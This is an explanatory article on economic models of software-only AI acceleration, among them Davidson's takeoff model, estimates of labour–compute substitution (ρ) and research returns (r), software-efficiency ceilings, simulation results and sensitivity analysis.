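| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 26 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 206 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

When ρ is below zero, labour and experiments are complements, so the fixed stock of chips limits how much research extra labour can add. At ρ = −0.4, no number of AI researchers can raise research more than 5.7-fold. With Davidson's parallelisation penalty, software progress can reach at most 3.2 times its starting pace. Growth would then slow down again, because each further improvement takes more work. The bottleneck also takes effect early, with the first tenfold increase in labour raising research only 2.4-fold.

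When ρ is zero, research has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in research requires a hundredfold increase in labour. When ρ is above zero, labour can replace experiments almost entirely. Taken literally, a ρ of 0.4 means that a company that lost all its experimental compute would still do 18% as much research as before. That is hard to believe of machine learning, though the formula could still be a good approximation for companies with plenty of chips.

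In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI objected that if the inputs are complements, software can speed itself up only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it cited a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI considered this degree of complementarity strong enough to make a software-only acceleration fizzle out.

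### Can better researchers get by with fewer experiments?

Davidson replied to this objection in the Forethought paper in April 2025. He criticised the objection's use of evidence from factories. A manufacturer that needs one machine per worker gains little from a second worker without a second machine, but a researcher who is short of chips can think harder about which experiment to run. The objection also extrapolates from ordinary differences between factories to a much larger change, a thousandfold increase in labour.

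The formula also counts only the quantity of labour. AI researchers might be faster or more capable than people, and so learn more from each experiment. They could stop unpromising runs early, find bugs before a run starts, or test an idea on a much smaller model. Past spending is a poor guide to how much such abilities would help, because AI companies can't hire enough people who have them. But even researchers with good judgement would still need experiments, and tests on small models can miss important results. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows in larger training runs.

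Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many equally useful experiments, both inputs double, so research output doubles whatever the value of ρ. The bottleneck then disappears even though the company has no more chips. Whether better algorithms have this effect on experiments may be the most important question in the debate, since it matters more than the exact value of ρ.

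The two kinds of efficiency needn't improve together, though. An algorithm that lets a finished model run on less computing power doesn't reduce what an experiment needs to train a new one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raises the possibility that experiments won't need much less computing power, and describes the assumption that cognitive labour alone drives efficiency as critical. Davidson's 2023 model treats hardware research in a similar way. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures the compute share there in physical FLOP instead of 2020-FLOP, so better algorithms don't increase that input.

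### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the evidence from factories with evidence from AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI from 2016, Google DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, in each case up to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. (The periods they list add up to only 25.)

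Their method relies on prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants to do research at the lowest cost will buy more computing per employee. If the relative price changes by 10% and computing per employee also changes by 10%, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 and ρ is 0. A larger response means that the two are substitutes, and a smaller one means that they are complements. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted this equation, with a separate constant for each company:

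log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of compute.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest model because experiments on small models may become less informative as the best models get bigger. The input is then the number of *near-frontier experiments*, which is research compute divided by the compute used for training, times an allowance for what researchers can learn at smaller scales. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with data uncertainty. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If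 σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because a unit of computing got cheaper while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. If the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of ten while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much. Suppose wages stay the same and a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. Measured in FLOPs, the company bought far more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace staff. Measured in near-frontier experiments, it kept paying for something that had become more expensive when it could have hired people instead, which suggests that staff can't replace experiments.

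The data for choosing between these descriptions have a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no separate record of research compute for each company and year. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies throughout the period. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

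The assumption also makes the second equation fit better than it should. The left side is research compute per employee, and the right side includes training compute. Since research compute is just a third of training compute, only the number of employees is left to explain. The near-perfect fit (R² of 0.98) is therefore weak evidence for the frontier version. The employee counts also include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job postings.

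Whitfill and Wu found the same contrast in every variation they tried. They don't settle on either version in the paper, because the raw-compute version has better data, but its estimate shouldn't have changed so much when they added training compute if it were right. (They first published the work as an online post with the same two estimates, so the post isn't independent evidence.)

If σ is below 1, their theory allows software to keep accelerating on fixed chips only if φ is above 1, meaning that past discoveries make even proportional improvements easier to find. Human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI. The values of φ that fit Davidson's estimates are 0.2 to 0.47.

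Past progress, however, gives a reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are the only limit on research. Davidson has pointed out that rising compute hasn't increased the number of these experiments, because frontier models grew as well. If they were the only limit, total research effort would have been roughly flat for a decade, and software growth should have fallen steadily. Measured progress shows no such decline. Perhaps human researchers got better at learning from small experiments, in which case AI systems skilled at research might do the same.

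A moderately negative ρ fits this record better than either estimate. It is also compatible with the frontier version, whose 95% range extends up to a σ of about 0.72 once data uncertainty is included. That value is almost the same as the estimate for manufacturing, but the data are so poor that the agreement doesn't mean much.

### Competition for the same chips

The ceilings in the table apply only if the company can't move chips to experiments from other uses. If AI researchers come to need very little compute, the company can use some of their chips for experiments. It could also use less compute for final training runs. With OpenAI's reported ratio from 2024, moving *all* training compute to research would quadruple experimental compute and raise the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to about 23. But the company would then never train a full-sized model with the improved algorithms, so only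 part of this gain is realistic.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for this competition by treating experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate inputs. It also includes data, which developers need to turn better algorithms into more capable AI. If any of these inputs is scarce, or if there is too little human labour for tasks that AI can't do, better AI speeds up algorithmic progress less. If a company only adds more AI researchers, each one becomes less useful as human labour or experimental compute becomes scarce.

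Not all recent models include experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves it out to focus on when AI labour can replace human labour. Even if such a model shows that human labour won't hold back an acceleration, a shortage of chips still could.

### What if compute is the only research input?

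Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the opposite approach to Davidson and leave labour out. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI agents complete half the time. It doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their main model, algorithms improve according to:

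dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

This is Davidson's equation with experimental compute in place of all research labour and β equal to 1 − φ. When compute grows steadily, software efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training compute grows at the same rate as experimental compute, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this slowdown would delay AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be longer, at seven years, because developers would reach that milestone later and so make more of the remaining progress at the slower rate.

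Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption. Because its equation omits labour, adding AI researchers can't speed up progress. They tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had used the training compute. This supports the assumed relationship between training compute and the time horizon, but it can't show whether labour or experiments produced the better algorithms.

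An appendix adds human labour with a Cobb–Douglas formula. If labour and compute slow down together, the forecast stays the same. That could easily happen with human staff, because a company with less money would hire fewer people and buy fewer chips. It is much less likely with AI labour, which can keep growing on existing chips as software improves.

METR found that faster growth in *training* compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. This is also some evidence against a model that includes only compute, but it isn't decisive, because faster growth in experimental compute could still have contributed.

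### How ignoring compute inflates the returns

Leaving compute out also distorts r, the returns to software research. If the supply of chips for experiments grew faster than the number of researchers, an estimate based on researchers alone attributes to them progress that came from the chips.

Suppose a leading AI company's research labour grows 1.6-fold a year, its computing power fourfold and its software efficiency 3.5-fold, all plausible round figures for early 2025. The labour figure roughly means that the company doubles its staff but loses some of the benefit because they work in parallel. As continuous rates, labour grows at 47%, compute at 139% and software at 125%. Dividing software's 125% by labour's 47% gives an r of 2.7.

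If researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, then compute has a weight of 0.4 in a Cobb–Douglas formula, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. With that weight, research input grows by 0.4 × 139% + 0.6 × 47%, or 84% a year, and r falls to 1.5.

The estimate needs a further correction when the number of chips is fixed, because an r of 1.5 assumes that both labour and compute double. If only labour doubles, research input rises by a factor of 2^0.6, and the return to labour is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. Accounting for the compute that experiments need has therefore cut the estimate to a third of its original value. The estimate was well above 1, the level at which AI labour could keep speeding up software progress on fixed chips, and is now slightly below it.

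The table also includes a case in which a tenfold cut in compute would slow researchers threefold. The last row uses Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI.

| Data | Weight on compute | r | Return to labour with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Round figures | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Round figures | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.3 |

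These figures measure only how much less compute developers need to reach the same capabilities. Better software also makes AI researchers more capable, and Davidson and Houlden doubled r to account for that. The same adjustment would raise the 0.9 to 1.8, but OpenAI's 0.3 only to about 0.6. The weight on compute is therefore as important as the rate of software progress, and much less studied. Ho and Whitfill used spending shares, which are a reasonable guide to the weight under Cobb–Douglas. But if labour and compute are complements, compute's share of spending will rise as AI labour becomes plentiful.

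Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller allowance for compute no longer growing, lowering r from 4 to 3. Davidson again justifies a small discount by arguing that researchers haven't been able to run more near-frontier experiments anyway, and that improvements after the main training run depend less on them. The allowance seems too small if ordinary, smaller experiments also contributed a lot to past progress.

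The 2023 estimate has the same bias, because Davidson divided progress on ImageNet by growth in the number of researchers alone. Elsewhere, the *Takeoff speeds report* roughly estimates that the world's computing power for AI grew about 60% a year between 2012 and 2018. If experimental compute in computer vision grew at that rate and had a weight of 0.4, total research input grew 36% a year instead of 20%. The raw estimate of r would then fall from 2.5 to 1.4, close to the 1.25 that Davidson reached by halving it for other reasons. If the number of chips were fixed, the return to labour would be about 0.9. A simulation that already has a separate share for compute should use 1.4, because 0.9 would count the shortage of chips twice.

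## Can software keep improving itself without more chips, and where does it stop?

Suppose AI does all software research and nobody adds any chips. Each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, progress accelerates on software improvements alone, which Davidson's 2023 report calls a "software singularity". Otherwise, progress slows until more chips arrive.

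In reality, companies would keep buying chips, but Davidson argues that assuming a fixed stock is still a useful simplification, because if software improves much faster than hardware, the number of chips barely changes over the period that matters. The question also matters for policy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware, and that rapid software progress would quickly make thresholds based on computing power outdated.

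### When does each doubling come sooner?

On a fixed stock of chips, the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency, A. After the parallelisation penalty, cumulative research R therefore grows by an amount proportional to A^λ each year. Since A is proportional to R^r, this gives:

dR/dt = constant × R^(r × λ)

Dividing by R gives the growth rate:

growth rate of R = constant × R^(r × λ − 1)

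If r × λ is above 1, the growth rate of cumulative research rises as research accumulates. Software efficiency grows r times as fast as cumulative research, so its growth rate rises too. If the product is below 1, both growth rates fall. Taken literally, the equation implies that a product above 1 makes software efficiency infinite in a finite time, a pattern Epoch AI calls hyperbolic progress, so the equation must stop holding at some point.

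Davidson illustrates the condition with 1,000 AI researchers who take a year to double cumulative research. With r at 1.25 and no parallelisation penalty, software efficiency rises 2.38-fold in that year, so the same chips can run 2,380 researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but the larger team finishes it in about ten months. If r were 0.8, the chips could run only 1,740 researchers, and the second doubling would take nearly 14 months.

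The acceleration is gradual. With r at 1.25, each doubling of software efficiency takes 13% less time than the last. Even an enormous r couldn't cut the time by more than half from one doubling to the next, because twice the efficiency gives only twice the researchers. Davidson therefore thinks a sudden takeoff is more likely to come from a quick transition to full automation than from the acceleration afterwards.

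The condition is much harder to meet while people still do part of the research. Under the simple Cobb–Douglas formula, with a fixed number of people and a fixed automated share f, research grows in proportion to A^f instead of A, so r × λ × f has to exceed 1. If r × λ is 1.25, AI has to do more than 80% of the tasks. The share that seems most plausible for leading companies in autumn 2026 is 20% to 35%. At 20%, r × λ would have to exceed 5, and at 35% it would have to exceed about 3. Until AI does most of the work, progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

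### Does 1.25 already include the parallelisation penalty?

If r is 1.25 and λ is 0.7, close to Davidson's best guess, the product is 0.875. The model's central estimate would then be below the threshold, and software progress would slow down after full automation.

Davidson didn't intend this. Historical growth rates give only the product r × λ, so the 1.25 already includes λ. Dividing it by a λ of 0.7 gives an r of about 1.79.

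The simulation's website could still mislead a careless user. Its best-guess settings include software returns (r) of 1.25, and it has a separate entry for the parallelisation penalty, to which Davidson and Houlden refer readers. If the simulation applies the penalty without first raising r, it turns an acceleration into a slowdown. With the correct pair of values, each doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes 9% less time than the last. With r at 1.25 and the penalty at 0.7, each takes 7% longer. A user can check which applies by letting human research grow steadily at 25% a year with no help from AI. Software growth should approach 31% a year if 1.25 already includes the penalty, but only 22% if it doesn't.

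Davidson and Houlden define r to include both λ and the importance of labour relative to computing power, so their r can be compared with 1 directly.

### How long would the first doubling take?

How long the first doubling takes is a separate question from whether later doublings are faster. If the work in Davidson's example is divided among 100 million AI researchers, the first doubling takes 15 days.

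This calculation leaves out the parallelisation penalty. By the time AGI arrives in the example, the human field has grown a hundredfold, from 20,000 researchers to 2 million, and if it has grown steadily, it still doubles software efficiency every two years. The AI workforce is 50 times as large, but with a parallelisation penalty of λ = 2/3 it gets only 13.6 times as much done, so the first doubling takes 54 days instead of 15. The 60-fold productivity advantage that Davidson gives AGI would cut this to a few days at most, before allowing for experiments.

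Changing the training requirement has an even larger effect. The example assumes AGI takes 1e32 FLOP to train. If it took 1e36, the same share of the training compute could run 10,000 times as many AI researchers, provided each needed no more compute to run.

In Davidson's simulations, software efficiency almost always doubles in under six months by the time AGI arrives, even when later doublings take longer. Progress can be very fast even while it is slowing down. Suppose the quickest doubling takes a week and r is 0.5, so that each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The next four doublings take 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, which makes software 16 times as efficient within 30 weeks.

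### What happens near the ceiling?

No algorithm could run AGI on a pocket calculator, so software efficiency must have a limit. The FTM models this limit by letting r fall towards zero. In the simplest rule, r falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement in software efficiency. Davidson uses this rule in the 2023 report to guess how long an acceleration could last. Davidson and Houlden also build it into their simulation.

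Suppose r starts at 1.25, with any parallelisation penalty already included, and the ceiling on software efficiency is 10 orders of magnitude away. r falls by 0.125 with each order of magnitude gained, so it reaches 1 after two. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last, even with 8 orders of magnitude still to go. Increasing cumulative research 10,000-fold would raise software efficiency by 3.9 orders of magnitude, compared with 5 if there were no ceiling.

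Under this rule, the acceleration lasts for a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the ceiling, where r is the starting value. That is a sixth of the way for an r of 1.2, half for 2, and two thirds for 3. A small error in r can therefore matter more than a large error in the position of the ceiling. If r is 1.2 instead of 2, the ceiling would have to be three times as far away for the acceleration to last as long.

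The straight-line decline in r is a guess. Davidson asked whether r should depend on how many orders of magnitude remain or on how close software efficiency is to its maximum in absolute terms. In the second case, software at a tenth of its maximum efficiency would have lost only a tenth of its r. Starting from 1.25, r would not fall to 1 until efficiency reached a fifth of the maximum, after 9.3 of the 10 orders of magnitude. With the same ceiling, progress could therefore accelerate for either 2 or 9.3 orders of magnitude, depending on the shape of the decline. Davidson and Houlden say their straight line "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen early if many improvements need huge experiments, or they might stay strong until software is close to its limit.

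As a rough comparison, r for computer chips averaged about 7 over the 10 orders of magnitude of progress up to 2008, then 4.3 over the next order of magnitude. It could have declined linearly or dropped suddenly after a long plateau, and two averages aren't enough to tell which. For AI, the most useful evidence would be repeated estimates of r in a single field over many orders of magnitude of progress.

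A second approach compares AI with the human brain, which proves that a system can learn to do research with a certain amount of computation. In 2023, Davidson guessed that after AGI there would be room for at least 3 orders of magnitude of improvement in the efficiency of running AI and 5 in training it. Training models that resemble larger-than-human brains might add another 4. Together, these gains would put the ceiling 12 orders of magnitude away. But the brain shows only that a certain efficiency is possible, so it is little help in estimating how much better software could get.

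### Why did Davidson put the chance at 65%?

In an appendix to the 2023 report, Davidson puts the probability of a software-only acceleration at about 65%, and guesses that it would last for 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of software improvement before doublings began to slow. After 2.5 orders of magnitude, the same chips would do about 300 times as much useful mental work.

Davidson first considers only improvements that let AI of fixed ability run on less compute. In image recognition, the compute needed fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017 while the number of researchers grew 19% a year, so r was about 2.9. Davidson then reduces this figure in steps:

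| Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.9 |
| Work on ImageNet probably grew faster than the rest of computer vision | 2.2 |
| Few researchers had tried to save compute before 2012, so some gains were one-off | 1.7 |
| Returns will worsen by the time AGI arrives | 1.1 |

The last step assumes that r falls by a third. Davidson says a fall of a half or two thirds would also be reasonable, and either would put r below 1. The chance of an acceleration through efficiency alone is therefore about even. A survey of algorithms in general leads to a similar answer, but the answer depends on the size of the problem. After adjustment, r is 1.6 for problems with a billion data points and 0.9 for those with a million.

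AI researchers would also make AI more capable, and Davidson thinks this raises r to about 3 and the probability to 85%. Part of the argument comes from experiments in 2021 by Andy Jones, who trained AI systems to play the board game Hex. Systems trained with ten times as much compute needed only a fifteenth as much compute during play to get the same result.

Suppose a company spends half its compute on training AI researchers and half on running them. If it doubles only the efficiency of running them, it gets twice as much research. If it also doubles the efficiency of training, it can train a system that needs half as much thinking to get the same result, so it gets four times as much research. Because the two gains multiply, the two values of r only need to add up to more than 1 for progress to accelerate. Davidson's discounted estimates are 1.1 for running and 1.2 for training, a total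 of 2.3.

The weak point is generalizing from Hex to AI research. In Hex, the system searches through possible moves, and searching longer reliably improves its play. Some research problems may need an idea that a weaker system would never find, however long it searched, which would make training more valuable than in Hex. Others may depend on an experiment, and even a more capable system would have to wait for the result.

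Human brains give Davidson another reason to expect large gains from capability. Extrapolating from the link between brain size, IQ and pay suggests that a brain twice as big would be about eight times as productive. If AI had a learning algorithm that scaled the same way, each doubling of its efficiency could take up to eight times as much work as the last without slowing progress, which corresponds to an r of only one third. The extrapolation goes far beyond the differences between real people, so it adds little support.

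Davidson then lowers the probability to 70% because a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments AI can run. This also cuts r from 3 to 2 and the expected length of the acceleration from 5 orders of magnitude to between 2 and 3. He doesn't lower the probability further because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could be enough even if each doubling of efficiency takes twice as many experiments as the last.

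A final reduction, to 65%, allows for the possibility that researchers find many new algorithms only because they get bigger computers. Chess programs give mixed evidence. The 2021 version of Stockfish can match the 1998 program Fritz with about 100 times less compute at an old level of hardware and about 500 times less at a newer level, which suggests that algorithms gain from scale. But the gap between the programs' ratings is larger on the old hardware, at about 1,000 points compared with 800 on the newer hardware.

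The adjustment for experiments looks too small. In the examples in the previous section, allowing for computing power reduced the return to AI labour on fixed chips to about a third of the original estimate, rather than two thirds. The same reduction would lower Davidson's r from 3 to about 1, which is the threshold. A probability near 50% would fit that calculation better than 65%.

### How large could the acceleration be?

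Davidson and Houlden ask how much progress would follow once AI can do all AI research. In their scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore increases 900-fold, and the number of chips then stays fixed. The simulation calculates the length of each doubling from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

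Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of AI labour suddenly doubles. It combines the parallelisation penalty, for which they use 0.6, with a weight of one half for labour as opposed to experiments, which gives 0.3. After each doubling, the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden run it many times with inputs drawn from these ranges:

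| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes mostly from guesses by AI researchers. Five of them, asked directly, said AI progress as a whole would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and their average implies a factor of 10 for software alone. Asking about each source of speed-up separately gave 28. The economic formula gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8 because they expect earlier AI systems to have already made the easiest improvements.

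For the ceiling, they start with the brain. Human learning over 30 years takes an estimated 1e24 operations, and they assume that developers train the first fully automated researchers with 1e28. AI could therefore improve by 4 orders of magnitude just to match human learning, with a range of 2 to 6. Then they list ways to do better than human learning:

| Possible gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More training data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 |
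| Learning only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

The low values multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high values to about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the distance to human learning puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

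The first row is the largest and perhaps the least certain. It takes a rule for training language models, about 20 pieces of text per parameter, and applies it to the brain's roughly 1e14 synapses. By that rule, a person would need far more experience than fits in one life, but a brain might not learn like a language model. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that the total is much bigger than any past gain. The largest measured gain they found was about 2 orders of magnitude over three years.

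### What the simulation predicts

The results compare progress from software alone with the recent pace of *all* AI progress, including the contribution of extra computing power:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into a year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

For comparison, the first ChatGPT came about three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came about three years after that. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI discovers a radically different approach.

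With the median inputs, almost all of the extra progress comes from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by how much research AI can do, has recently doubled every three months. An initial eightfold speed-up reduces this to 11 days. With r at 1.2, the next doubling takes only about 3% less time. The pace peaks at a third above its level just after the speed-up, when each doubling takes just under nine days, and by the end of the year a doubling takes 17 days. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, equivalent to 4.4 years of AI progress. At a constant 11 days, it would have doubled 32 times, so the acceleration adds only about three doublings.

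The next table shows the effect of changing the initial speed-up or r, with the other inputs at their medians.

| Initial speed-up | Starting r | Doublings in the first year | Years of recent AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 35 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 88 (the ceiling) | 11 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 53 | 6.6 |

These figures count eight doublings as a year of AI progress, because software accounts for half of the total. (A footnote in the paper uses four to set the ceiling. In that case, the ceiling would never be more than 64 doublings away, and no run could reach the 80 that make up ten years of progress.)

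A high r has the most dramatic effect, since software can reach the ceiling within the year, but an r above 1 isn't enough to ensure this. The roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at all after the initial speed-up follows almost directly from the range that Davidson and Houlden chose for r. On the logarithmic scale they use, 58% of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. The 60% therefore isn't independent support for the 65% in Davidson's earlier report.

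They also test two changes to the scenario. In one, AI companies have to train each new generation of AI more quickly as progress speeds up, so they use some of the software improvements to shorten training instead of making AI more capable. If the pace of progress would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six, which barely changes the results.

The other change introduces AI gradually over five years, while computing power is still growing. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to this version's starting inputs. It has a higher r, 1.7 instead of 1.2, and a more distant ceiling, because it begins before AI has made the easier improvements.

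If better software only let the same AI run on less compute, without making it more capable, they estimate that r would be between 1 and 2, so software progress could still accelerate. This conclusion doesn't depend on converting gains in intelligence into an equivalent number of workers, which is the most speculative step in their main estimate. The result would be a rapidly growing number of similar AI researchers, who might not be much cleverer than before.

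### The strongest doubts

Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It includes no pauses for safety checks or for people to understand what the AI has done, and it assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past. These simplifications tend to make the model overestimate the speed of progress. Holding computing power fixed has the opposite effect, since real companies would probably keep adding chips.

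The assumption about pauses may be less realistic than it looked in 2025, because leading companies now discuss limits on how quickly AI may help build its successors. Part of the initial speed-up may also happen before AI can do everything. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast in the year to October 2026, which suggests that some of the acceleration is arriving while people still do much of the research. If so, AI will have used up more of the easy improvements before full automation, and the final jump will be smaller than a comparison with 2020 to 2024 implies.

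Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose 2025 essay Davidson and Houlden discuss, doubt that a software-only acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude. Davidson's figure is 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, but the gap is small given how uncertain r is. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away and r falls linearly, the acceleration lasts for 1 order of magnitude if r starts at 1.1 and 2.5 if it starts at 1.3. No existing data set can distinguish those two starting values.

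Another objection is that only so many researchers can usefully work at once. With λ at two thirds, a million times as many researchers make progress 10,000 times as fast, however many there were before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Today's tools therefore limit how much research effort can help. Better tools could raise the limit later, so the argument doesn't rule out very fast progress eventually.

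The time that training runs take seems like the most serious problem with forecasts of doublings that take days. An AI researcher can read and write code much faster than a person, but a training run that takes three weeks on the available chips still takes three weeks unless the researcher can learn the same thing from a smaller run. The constant λ comes from fields in which the number of researchers grew gradually, and the formula may fail altogether when the workforce grows 900-fold almost overnight. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for their λ value of 0.6.

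The threshold itself is better supported. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* also reduces the question to whether a combination of parameters passes a threshold, and it predicts that one of those parameters will fall as software approaches the theoretical limit of the available hardware. This threshold follows from the equation for research, so critics mostly dispute whether that equation still applies and what values its parameters should take.

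## Which of the model's results depend most on its software assumptions?

The FTM has 16 main inputs and about 50 lesser ones, and most of them are guesses. To find out which guesses matter most, Davidson moved each input from a conservative value to an aggressive one while leaving the others alone. The inputs with the most influence on the length of takeoff were, in order:

1. the training requirement for AGI
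2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the parallelisation penalty, λ
4. the returns to software research, r
5. how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. the substitution parameter, ρ, for research tasks
7. how far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run

Neither of the top two inputs on the list describes software research. The third, fifth and sixth affect both software and hardware research, so r is the only purely software input. The list does not include the software ceiling.

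The training requirement ranks first because it affects both the size of the gap between the 20% mark and AGI and how fast developers cross it. If today's largest training run is only 3 orders of magnitude short of AGI, the gap can't be wider than that. And if AGI takes relatively little compute to train, the largest run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when AI reaches the 20% mark, so developers can cross much of the gap just by raising that share.

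The ranking is for takeoff speed, one of several results the simulation produces. The table uses the 10,000 random runs on the model's *Monte Carlo analysis* page.

| Result | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |
| Years from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Years from 20% to 100% of research tasks | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
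| Years from doubling human cognitive output to multiplying it by ten | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| Years from 5% to 20% annual growth in world output | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

### The date of full automation

In the best-guess run, AI could automate everything in 2044. That date moves to 2038 with an AGI requirement of 1e33 FLOP and a gap of 3 orders of magnitude, and to 2050 with a requirement of 1e39 FLOP and a gap of 6. Epoch AI also repeated the random runs with a median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, and the median date fell from 2043 to 2034. In both comparisons, the date shifts by about two years for each order of magnitude in the requirement.

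Raising r from 1.25 to 2.5 brings AGI forward by about three years, about the same effect as lowering the training requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude. The effect is this large because doubling r adds 25 percentage points a year to software growth before wake-up. By a rough calculation, the extra growth multiplies software efficiency by nearly 40, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, by the median wake-up date in mid-2036. Davidson gives a range of 2 to 5 years for the effect of assuming a faster software trend.

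λ can move the date by a similar amount. Trent Kannegieter lowered it from 0.7 to 0.1 on the model's website, which delayed full automation by about five years under the best-guess settings. A λ of 0.1 is extreme, since ten times as many researchers would do only 26% more useful work. The result is also hard to interpret. If the simulation raises r to match past progress, the change mainly weakens the contribution of AI labour, but if r stays at 1.25, human research slows down too. The same change has a bigger effect with conservative settings, according to *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*.

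That comparison starts from full automation in 2040, rather than 2044, probably because the website includes the option of longer thinking. This option changes the date by five years, which is a larger effect than doubling r has. A reviewer of Davidson's draft argued in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the main results should include the trade-off because the case for including it was strong and its effect was large.

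The training requirement is also the input with the least independent support. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) explains that the FTM and Epoch AI's GATE both estimate it using Cotra's method. Therefore, if the two models agree on a date, that is weak evidence that the date is right.

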